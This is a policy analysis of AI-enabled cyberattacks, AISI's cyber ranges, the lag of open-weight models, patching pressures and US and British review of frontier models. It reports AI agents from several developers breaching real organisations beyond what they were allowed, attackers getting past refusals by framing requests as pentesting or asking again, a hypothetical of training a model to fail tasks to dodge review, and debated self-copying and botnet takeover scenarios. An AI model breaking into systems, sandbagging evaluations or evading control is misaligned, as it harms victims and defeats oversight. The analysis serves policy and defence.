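In late November an attack disrupted the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. The Prime Minister told MPs that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* says this was not a completed forensic finding, and the department was still investigating in early December.

Attackers with AI are clearly doing real damage, but these cases don't show that range scores predict it, because attackers seldom needed the skills that a hard range tests. The FBI found that they mostly connected ARTEX to DeepSeek's cheaper models, which didn't visibly resist requests framed as penetration testing (Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*). The NCSC saw them use default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. Trying leaked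 passwords at scale doesn't require a model that can solve Zero Energy. In November the NCSC's Richard Horne said he expected an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, and attributed it to long-tolerated weaknesses that attackers can now find at scale, not to new methods of attack (ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*).

This supports the officials who put hardening first. It doesn't show that frontier models without safeguards would be harmless if criminals used them, because few criminals seem to have had one. The closest thing to a trial was an accident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, so other models got into a real company months before Astra solved the range.

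The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents stealing the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, and using them to run further searches for credentials. An attacker who charges the computing to someone else can afford many more attempts than AISI's fixed test budgets allow.

Few success rates for real attacks are available, and they need careful interpretation. iAfrica reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customer environments in the ConnectWise attack, about 7% of the more than 2,250 that the attackers tried to enter. Because the attackers came in through a supplier, this rate doesn't measure ARTEX's ability to break in from outside.

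The security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. According to iAfrica, the group compromised at least nine of them, or around 4%. The Vanguard USA says CrowdStrike reported about 140 breaches in 11 days. The two figures may cover different periods, or one outlet may have confused targets with victims. If the lower figure is right, ARTEX was a low-effort way to find a few weak networks, but the higher figure would be much more alarming.

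### How Irregular and AISI can both be right

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened targets", but the model later solved AISI's hardened network in all 11 completed runs.

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite gives models goals to achieve on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra completed 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database, a browser component and an up-to-date mobile device. Neither model completed any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

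Part of the explanation is that the two organisations set different kinds of target. Irregular's published examples each concern a single product, and if the model can't break that product, it fails. Zero Energy was a network of many machines and services, and the model only had to find one complete route through it. Suppose that a network has ten services and the model has a 30% chance of finding a useful flaw in each. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. (A real route usually takes several flaws in sequence, so this exaggerates the advantage, but the attacker still gets to choose among routes.)

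Both tests also left out some protections. In the browser test, Irregular had disabled the *sandbox*, which normally confines an attacker who has taken over one part of the browser. With it on, Astra would have needed a second flaw to escape. The router error and the missing Windows protections made Zero Energy easier too. Neither result shows GPT-6 Astra beating a target with all its protections in place, so AISI's success doesn't contradict Irregular's conclusion.

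Labels such as "hardened" and "Elite" are also test designers' predictions of difficulty, and they can be wrong. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones. AISI expected Zero Energy to last until the end of the year. Officials who rely on a model's failure against "fully hardened" targets should ask what those targets were and whether any of their networks resemble them.

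### The case for familiar controls

Some experienced security professionals think the public debate no longer reflects how attacks work. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complains that people are using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". He takes the agents' intrusions seriously, but rejects the argument that because AI can hack some things, it will control everything.

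The sceptics are most convincing when they dispute the most extreme claims. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, said that people could not unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, a former GCHQ specialist, answers that the strongest models run only on machines that are "functionally supercomputers", which are almost all in data centres. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents might build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that could take over the whole internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, calls this "not a credible warning" because Amodei doesn't explain how the attack would work, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police.

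Martin is right to demand the missing steps. But the hospital learns little about its own risk from seeing a takeover of the internet refuted. A model can do harm without copying itself anywhere, by attacking over the internet from the data centre where it already runs, as OpenAI's agents did. Tait's argument also covers only the strongest models, and attackers have done a lot of damage with cheaper ones.

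The more practical claim is that known controls can contain the threat. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, wants companies to monitor their agents, restrict their permissions and detect odd behaviour, and accepts some loss of speed and capability. The attacks of 2026 are good evidence for using known controls on the victims' side too, because so many of the attacks relied on weak logins and exposed systems.

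Some of the NCSC's advice exploits the way agents work. Its November guidance recommends *honeytokens*, such as fake credentials placed where no legitimate user would look. An agent that finds one sets off an alarm and wastes part of its budget on a dead end, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Error messages that reveal nothing useful should also slow an agent, because it plans its next move from the last response.

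Zero Energy is the main evidence against these experts' view, and AISI published it after they had spoken. The network had many familiar controls but no one to respond to an alarm, and the Astra models got through every time. The case for familiar controls now depends more on detecting and responding to attackers than on keeping them out, and small organisations often can't afford a team to do that.

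Automation is harder for defenders than for attackers. An attacker can run an agent without caring what it breaks, whereas a hospital must be sure that an automated defence won't shut down a ward's systems over a false alarm. The NCSC's Dave Chismon calls it an "inconvenient truth" that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow while automated defence struggles to keep up (ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*). The sceptics' case is therefore strong where organisations put the controls in place and staff them, but weaker elsewhere.

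### What would settle it

AISI's next tests, with starting points both outside and inside the network, should help to measure the chance of getting a foothold. Officials would learn more if the tests also included a real security team. The team shouldn't know when an attack will come, and on some days there should be none, so that testers can count false alarms. Testers would then compare how long the model takes to reach its goal with how long the team takes to contain it. This would be expensive, because twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace last 185 hours, or about 23 eight-hour shifts for everyone on duty.

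Testers also need to find out how much a model helps a human attacker. AISI did not measure this, and it remains unknown for the 2025 campaign. Testers could randomly assign volunteers to attack the same range with or without the model, and test novices and professionals separately. If 20% succeed without the model and 50% with it, a trial would need about 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

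Finally, governments need figures for attempted attacks as well as successful ones. If confirmed AI-assisted breaches doubled next year, attackers might have succeeded at a higher rate or attacked twice as many organisations, or investigators might have got better at recognising AI. Infrawatch, a threat-intelligence firm, has found 8,105 machines running agentic hacking frameworks, but that count doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

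The NCSC could record, for each incident it supports, whether attackers used AI, how investigators know, and how the attackers got in. These records would still miss some uses of AI, because a victim sees the requests but not what generated them. ARTEX is relatively easy to recognise because it is noisy, but a quieter tool might go unrecorded. Developers can see what people ask their models to do, but often not whether an attack worked. Matching their records with the NCSC's would give a much better estimate of how often attacks succeed, at least when the developer can monitor the model used.

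## How much time do access limits buy, and can defenders use it?

If AISI's ranges are a fair guide to what a frontier model can do inside an unmonitored network, governments gain time by keeping such models away from criminals and hostile states. They gain only time, because attackers will eventually get a comparable model. AISI's measurements suggest a delay of four to seven months, or less if attackers get around the restriction. Defenders can find a great many flaws and write patches for them in that time, but installing the patches is often the slowest step. Access limits give little protection during that step because attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch.

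### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. AISI tested the models on its ranges and on 70 of its narrow tasks, with five attempts at each task. It then matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases.

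Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself a frontier model. The usual summary of "four to seven months" therefore slightly understates V4-Pro's lag, but attackers can use whichever open model is best. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

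If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a model four months behind the frontier can handle tasks roughly 55% as long as the frontier model can (2^(−4/4.7) ≈ 0.55). A model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long.

The open models are also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Refusals were only a minor obstacle, as V4-Pro declined tasks occasionally and AISI then asked again.

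Later that month Britain and the United States jointly tested a stronger Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It was much weaker at writing exploits. On 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never produced an exploit that could run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did for 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if the American models had refused to write exploits for Kimi K3 to learn from.

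Even so, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it, in April, so an open-weight model took only about three months to repeat the result at all, though much less reliably. Low reliability is less of a problem for criminals than for testers. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. (One success in ten is also thin evidence of the true rate.)

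The NCSC's Peter Haigh applied these lags to the models that solved Zero Energy. Assuming a lag of four to six months, he concluded that open models with "Astra-comparable cyber capabilities" were likely during 2027, Help Net Security reports. Counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November 2026, they would arrive between mid-March and mid-May 2027.

The forecast could easily be off by some months. AISI warned that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Kimi K3's exploit scores suggest that open models had not made such a jump by July. The American limits on rented chips may slow Chinese developers further. But a Chinese intelligence agency doesn't need to wait for a Chinese company to publish a model's weights, and could presumably use the model as soon as the company had trained it.

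### Shorter routes to the same model

Attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight equivalent if they can get the restricted model or a close copy of it. Suppose defenders get a model on day 0, and let each *T* be the day on which attackers get the same capability by a particular route:

*head start* = min(*T*(open equivalent), *T*(stolen weights), *T*(copied through outputs), *T*(failed safeguards))

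The head start is therefore never longer than AISI's lag and may be much shorter. If an open equivalent is six months away and there is a 10% chance each month (an invented figure) that one of the other routes opens, the head start has a 53% chance of lasting the full six months.

These routes differ in how much damage they do. A developer can't take back stolen weights, but it can block a jailbreak or a stolen account once it notices. Copying a model through its outputs takes time and probably yields a weaker model. Access limits can slow this copying further, because a rival developer can't train on the answers of a model it can't query. They may therefore lengthen the open-weight lag.

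For the delay to help, defenders must also have access to the model while attackers do not. The American export order of June 2026 cut both groups off from Fable 5 for about 18 days, so it gave defenders no head start with that model.

### From discovery to an installed fix

A software flaw usually goes through four stages on its way to being fixed:

1. Someone finds the flaw and works out that it is dangerous.
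2. The software's maintainer writes a fix and tests that it doesn't break anything else.
3. The maintainer publishes the fix, and hosting companies, device makers and Linux distributors add it to their own products.
4. Each organisation installs it, restarts its systems and checks that they are both working and safe.

An access limit can protect the first two stages. While the flaw is secret, attackers have to find it themselves, which is harder with a weaker model. This protection largely ends at the third stage, because attackers may not need a frontier model to work out the flaw from the patch.

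Repair times in the British public sector fell from 50 days to eight, which gives some idea of how fast defenders can work. A lag of four to seven months, or about 120 to 210 days, is long enough for two to four complete repair cycles of 50 days, or 15 to 26 cycles of eight days. More cycles help because one search seldom finds every flaw, and a second flaw often turns up near the first.

These figures probably cover only the last stage, installing the patch, since they come from a service that monitors systems already in use. If finding a flaw and writing a patch take another 60 days, one full cycle takes 110 days at the old speed and 68 at the new. The same lag then leaves time for one cycle at the old speed and one to three at the new. Faster installation helps, but writing the patch becomes the bottleneck.

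Some systems can't be patched, however long the lag is. ITPro notes that the energy sector has many old systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet, and that machinery in such sectors often can't support modern security controls. Haigh adds that until owners replace or disconnect such internet-facing systems, they should assume that someone may already have broken in. Four months is enough time to disconnect a machine, but usually not to replace a power station's control system.

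Developers keep releasing better models, so restricting each one at first gives defenders a new head start every time. Suppose trusted partners find 100 serious flaws a month with the newest model, organisations take ten months to remove each one, and open models can find the same flaws after five. Attackers with open models could then find about 500 unfixed flaws at any moment. If organisations could remove each flaw within five months, there would be none to find, apart from those that published patches reveal. Protection therefore depends on the difference between the time organisations take to repair flaws and the time open models take to catch up, and governments may find the repair time easier to change.

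### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on PHP. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif found a way to exploit two flaws in it, later called PHP2Shell. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains the mistake. When a PHP process runs out of memory, it jumps to its clean-up routine, even if it was halfway through building a piece of data. The clean-up routine treats the half-built data as complete. An attacker who has arranged the leftover fragments can therefore make the server run code of their choice, without a password.

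PHP's maintainers had known about the problem for two years. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, they hadn't thought it was exploitable and couldn't agree on a fix that kept other people's extensions working. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. AI helped turn the problem into a working attack, but Daniel Card, a consultant at the security firm Xservus, says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a human decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

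The flaws then stayed secret for 51 to 81 days, depending on when in August Calif found them. PHP had planned for everyone to release the fix together, but ITPro reports that details leaked two days early (Hackaday says one day) and that one company published its patch ahead of the others. PHP rushed out its fix on 21 October, and attackers began scanning for unpatched servers within hours.

The FBI, the NSA and CISA told organisations that day to patch immediately or take affected systems offline. The Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, as did cyber.gov.au, which carried the official Australian guidance on what to do.

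Installing the patch was often difficult. Websites on shared hosting had to wait for the hosting company. According to Tom's Hardware, 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the maintainers no longer supported, so they got no official fix, although some distributors adapted it for older versions. Owners also had trouble confirming that they were safe. Version numbers were unreliable, and Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 said outside scans "got misleading answers in both directions". A month later, The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open* (2026) reported that researchers using AI had found another vulnerability in PHP with much the same effect, and administrators had to patch their systems again.

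Even so, the damage was much smaller than many had feared. About three weeks after the patch, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. One reason is that attackers need to know the target's exact PHP version and build. Card saw no sign of mass exploitation, though he warned that earlier break-ins may still be discovered.

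This episode shows how defenders can use a head start, but access limits may have had little to do with it. Tom's Hardware credits the discovery to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public in July. If that is right, defenders had a head start because Calif looked first and kept quiet. A criminal with an account and a way past the safeguards could have looked too.

### The outages of November

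In the week starting 12 November, a series of large American systems failed. Microsoft's email went down for millions of people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide, JPMorgan Chase customers couldn't reach their money, and Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay had outages. On Tuesday 17 November, the NSA's internal network, which carries classified information, went offline, and the agency staggered its employees' arrival times.

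The NSA's outage is the only one an official has publicly tied to flaws found with AI, as Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) points out. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Fox Business that patching PHP had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected". The NSA itself mentioned only routine maintenance, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

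| Outage | Explanation on the record | Did anyone on the record tie it to patches for AI-found flaws? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA internal network | "Temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" | Yes, Clayton |
| FAA ground stop | Routers flooded the network during telecommunications work | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | "Software bug in on-premises hardware", not cyber-related | No |
| Microsoft 365 | An earlier upgrade of network capacity | No, and Microsoft said AI was not involved |

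The wider claim, that rushed patches caused most of the outages, comes mainly from unnamed sources. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report, based on three people familiar with the talks, that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately made this claim to members of Congress. Stanciuc's outlet had not verified the report. Two more unnamed people told Nextgov that most of the outages appeared to be linked to rapid patching, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, makes a similar claim on the record in FOX 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages*, saying that companies are deploying fixes too quickly and "end up breaking the systems".

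At a House hearing on 18 November, officials were more confident in ruling out a cyberattack. FBI deputy director Christopher Raia said there was "no indication whatsoever" of malicious cyber activity, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said nothing indicated that the outages were related. CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* reports that Representative Dan Goldman asked Clayton several times whether internal software work had caused the NSA's outage. Clayton would say only that there was no sign of outside attackers, although he had given the cause on television the day before. Senator Chuck Schumer found the timing too coincidental and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official view by 1 December.

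The official finding and the unnamed sources' claim could both be true. Several organisations could each have broken their own systems in the same week by patching in a hurry, with no attacker and no technical connection between the failures. But this does not fit the FAA's outage, which began with a hardware installation, and it remains unproven for the banks and technology companies.

On 21 October, the NSA joined in telling everyone to patch at once. If Clayton is right, the same patching took down the agency's own network 27 days later. That failure alone is a warning about how fast organisations can patch, because the NSA has far more money and expertise than a hospital or a town council.

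There are also many more patches to install. Microsoft's October batch had about 1,400, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc. If each patch independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping an important system from restarting, installing 170 would carry a 16% chance of at least one failure, and installing 1,400 would carry a 75% chance. The real risk per patch is unknown, and few organisations need every patch, but an eightfold increase makes a failure much more likely unless testing improves.

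Organisations usually install a patch on a few machines first, watch for problems and then update the rest. They don't have time for this once attackers are studying the patch. Maintainers therefore need to do more of the testing beforehand, while the flaw is still secret, and a longer lag helps them most at this stage. Mullin also suggested that companies warn customers before taking systems offline for large updates.

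### What defenders lose

The strongest objection to access limits is that defenders also need the restricted model. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the most capable closed systems. When a developer restricts a model to a few partners, nearly all defenders lack that access. An excluded company can still use public and open-weight models, so it may be no worse equipped than its attackers. But the company wants to find every flaw, because attackers need only one.

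Supporters of trusted-partner access reply that most organisations don't need the model themselves. Thousands of hospitals run the same web servers and operating systems, so one capable team can find a flaw for all of them. In one early example reported by ASPI, Calif used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to find a serious flaw in Java, which Oracle then patched. ASPI also reports that NATO's communications agency looks for bugs and deploys fixes under OpenAI's Daybreak programme.

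This reply is convincing for shared software, but less so for a flaw that exists in only one place, such as a hospital's in-house booking system or an administration page left open to the internet. Still, if the British government's code-scanning trial is a guide, a hospital could probably find most of these local flaws using a model without access limits.

Access limits hinder defenders less if developers admit more partners, but each added partner makes a leak more likely. If each of 100 partners has a one-in-200 chance of losing control of an account during the restriction, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. A developer can close a stolen account, so this is a smaller risk than theft of the model's weights. The risk seems worth taking for partners that maintain widely used software, but it is harder to justify for an organisation that would only scan its own network.

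Even generous access wouldn't have solved the problem for PHP's maintainers, who already knew about the bug but lacked the people to fix it. In *PHP*, The Week's round-up of press comment, Chris Stokel-Walker of The Guardian argues that large technology companies, which use such software for free, could easily pay for more maintainers. Government is short of staff too. CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, according to Mother Jones, and in the spring the administration proposed cutting its programmes by $700 million. Clearinghouses like Gold Eagle can sort the reports that AI produces, but people still have to write each fix, and others have to restart the servers and check that they come back up.

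## Should review be voluntary and secret, or required and published?

A government can test a model, or influence who gets it first, only if the developer hands it over before release. Britain and the United States ask developers to do this, while the EU and California impose legal duties. How much to publish is a separate choice. British reviews are voluntary but mostly public, and a bill before Congress would make American reviews compulsory but leave them with an intelligence agency. Secrecy is easy to justify for the test questions, but for little else that the American government has withheld. Whether reviews should be compulsory is harder to judge, because few facts about the voluntary ones are public.

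### What secrecy protects

Campus Technology points out that publishing the NSA's benchmark could help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems. A criminal group could use the tasks to pick the best open-weight model, and a developer in a rival state could train its models on them.

A published threshold could help a developer avoid review. Suppose a model counts as covered if it solves at least 60% of 200 tasks, and a new model solves 128 of them, or 64%. The developer could train it to fail nine of those tasks. The model would then score 59.5% and avoid review while keeping nearly all its hacking skill.

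The American government has also withheld information that would help with neither of these tricks:

| What officials could publish | What secrecy protects | What secrecy costs |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and working exploits | Defenders, and the value of the test | Outsiders can't find errors in the test |
| The exact threshold | The test, against developers who aim just below it | Developers can't tell whether they are covered |
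| Names of reviewed models | Launch plans, until release | Nobody can see who takes part |
| Broad results | Perhaps a hint about which model is worth stealing | Customers and defenders learn less about the danger |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Very little | Nobody can check for favouritism |
| Rules for handling a developer's model | Very little | Smaller developers can't prepare |

In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of the review, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know who decides that a model is a risk, whether independent experts take part and how a developer can appeal. Officials could answer all three questions without revealing any test questions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* also suggests dividing the threshold into a detailed benchmark that stays classified and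 a public screen, based on computing power or capability, that developers could use to see whether to expect a review.

American regulators already publish much more in other fields. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the review with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which combine published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. The comparison is imperfect because details of an AI cyber evaluation, unlike those of a drug trial, could help someone carry out an attack. But a government can report how capable a model is without explaining how to copy the attack. AISI, for example, has published success rates, running times and costs for its hardest cyber range, but not the steps needed to complete it.

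### The case for asking rather than ordering

Voluntary review is quick to set up. American officials say they designed theirs within the 60 days allowed. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce the duties on frontier developers until August 2026. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, which would mean about a 34-fold increase in two years. A law that specified tests could therefore be out of date before anyone enforced it. Legislators can reduce this problem by writing a general duty and leaving the tests to an agency, much as the EU has done with its Code of Practice.

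Developers may also be more candid with an agency that can't punish them. The Congressional Research Service expects companies in the American review to collaborate more closely on security, but also to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. A company's lawyers would probably let its engineers answer more freely if the answers couldn't lead to a fine.

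Many opponents of required review worry most about China. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. In AISI's cyber tests, leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, and a 30-day delay would equal 14–25% of that gap. The developer would lose sales during the delay but keep the skill it had already built, and the government could do much of its testing while the developer did its own. The five senators feared that *unpredictable* restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. If so, a published rule might do less damage than an informal request just before a launch.

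Another objection is that officials could abuse review for political ends. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a government able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, which might begin with safety and end with what a model may say. The Center for American Progress, on the left, similarly fears that officials could, for example, secretly choose the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The institute's concern is an argument against vetting models at all, whereas the centre wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

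The centre's remedy seems better, because refusing to pass a licensing law wouldn't remove the government's existing leverage. The Commerce Department used that leverage to take two Anthropic models offline without such a law.

### What the American review leaves out

The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage, which could arise partly because some companies have little reason to take part. A company that sells to the Pentagon wants good relations with the government, but a start-up with a strong hacking model and no federal customers might not bother. "Covered frontier model" also has no public definition, so Congress can't tell whether a company that didn't take part should have.

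Limited resources are another weakness. The research service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the vulnerability clearinghouse for 2027, and that it is unclear who will do the technical work of benchmarking. NIST's AI centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, quoted in Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026), says the centre has fewer staff and less computing power than the companies it tests. If the results stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether a review was thorough or was cut short by a lack of staff.

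The review also depends heavily on one official. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is faulty, no outside expert could notice. There are also no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether a company qualifies.

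Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These are non-profit bodies that do technical work for the government. They already have secure facilities, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The government's approval scheme for cloud services, FedRAMP, works in a similar way. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does.

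Adding another assessor would help to catch technical errors and make favouritism harder. It would do less to make reviews independent of the government, because the Pentagon would choose the assessors and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The public wouldn't necessarily learn more about the results. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost.

NIST's centre has its own problem with independence. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that its previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, and that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic. The concern had some basis, since a former employee of a developer may have a conflict of interest. But the centre has no permanent basis in law, which makes it easier for an administration to change the centre's leaders or mission during a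 dispute with a company.

### Is it really voluntary?

Review is legally voluntary, since the order doesn't authorise licences and a developer can decline to take part. In practice, the government can put pressure on developers who refuse, because it controls exports, buys AI, funds research and helps to choose the trusted partners. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

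Secrecy adds to the pressure to take part. The newsletter hightechir points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a company must talk to the government to learn whether its model is covered. It also cites the Council on Foreign Relations, which expects American laboratories to take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later".

The Center for American Progress concludes that the country effectively has a licensing system. Its main evidence is the export order against Anthropic and the request to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. However, the dispute with Anthropic was over a model it had already released, not over a refusal to undergo review. The order is strong evidence that the government can punish a developer, but not that it will punish one for skipping review, which no developer is publicly known to have tried.

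The White House also agreed to a request from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, according to a Politico report cited by Campus Technology. An A/B test compares two versions of a product, usually by giving them to different users. The concession could matter because two checkpoints of the same model may differ a good deal in hacking skill. If the tests involve outside users, some people could get a version that no official has examined.

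Review is therefore voluntary in law, but a large American developer has less choice than the word suggests. It faces some of the pressure of a licensing system without the usual protections, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this "the worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and applied after the fact. Chinese developers feel little of this pressure. Axios' source said China "doesn't care" about being in the US government's good graces.

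### Four ways to review a model

| | Must developers take part? | Who tests? | What does the public learn about hacking skill? | Can the reviewer stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Order 14409 | No | NSA and other agencies | Nothing, unless officials or developers choose to tell | No, though Commerce may use export controls |
| Britain | No | AISI | Success rates, times and costs for selected models | No |
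| EU | Yes | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission can test too | Little, because full reports go to the AI Office | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | The developer | A framework and a summary, with sensitive passages removed | No |

None of these approaches combines compulsory testing with detailed published results on cyber capability. The British results are the most useful to a hospital deciding how urgently to act, but AISI can publish results only for the models developers let it test. The Commission has the strongest formal powers, but it is too early to tell whether it will use them well.

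A company might be most careful if it knew that a regulator could act on a bad result and that customers would hear about it. But a developer that expects publication to embarrass it may look less hard for problems in its own tests. Compulsory outside testing would reduce that temptation.

### What has happened so far

The record on disclosure is poor. Four cases from 2026 show how long the public waited:

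| Incident | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, the victim | 5 days from the start of the attack |
| OpenAI's agent at Medicare, June | Australia's prime minister, after OpenAI told his government | 98 days |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models, from April | Anthropic | Up to about four months |
| Breach by Google's Gemini, May | Google confirmed it | Roughly four months |

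The victim disclosed the attack first, before it knew whose agents were responsible. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations said that AI companies had "not been fully transparent" about such incidents. They asked for government standards and compulsory independent audits.

Some of the companies had not noticed the intrusions, so these delays don't show that companies hid what they knew. In the Medicare case, more than half of OpenAI's delay came before it noticed the breach, so a reporting duty alone would have solved only part of the problem.

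Participation in pre-release review looks better, at least among the largest companies. Five American developers have testing agreements with NIST's centre, and two have said they showed particular models to the government before release. But signing an agreement or attending a White House meeting doesn't mean a company has submitted every important model.

A release that changed because of a government test is harder to find. OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 by 13 days at the government's request, but neither side has published a test result that explains the request. Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards only after the model was on sale. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra days before its release, but no public evidence shows that the results changed OpenAI's plans.

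The clearest changes to a launch came from developers' own judgements, as with Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also says outside testers helped strengthen its safeguards. That is some support for voluntary cooperation, but weaker support for relying on it when a test result would prevent a launch.

### What the developers want

OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company can consistently dislike informal control by the White House and still want a law. Anthropic took a similar position after the export order in June.

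Three days after OpenAI's call, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging slower progress in AI capability. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump replied by asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

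Companies that call for regulation may have ordinary business reasons. A national rule also binds their competitors, and it might replace stricter state laws. Large companies can also afford compliance staff that a start-up can't. These motives don't make the proposals wrong, but a general call for regulation reveals little about which rules a company would accept. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) finds it unclear how much oversight the companies would tolerate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked for freedom to run A/B tests even under a voluntary scheme.

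### Bills in Congress

The most direct proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. A developer could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

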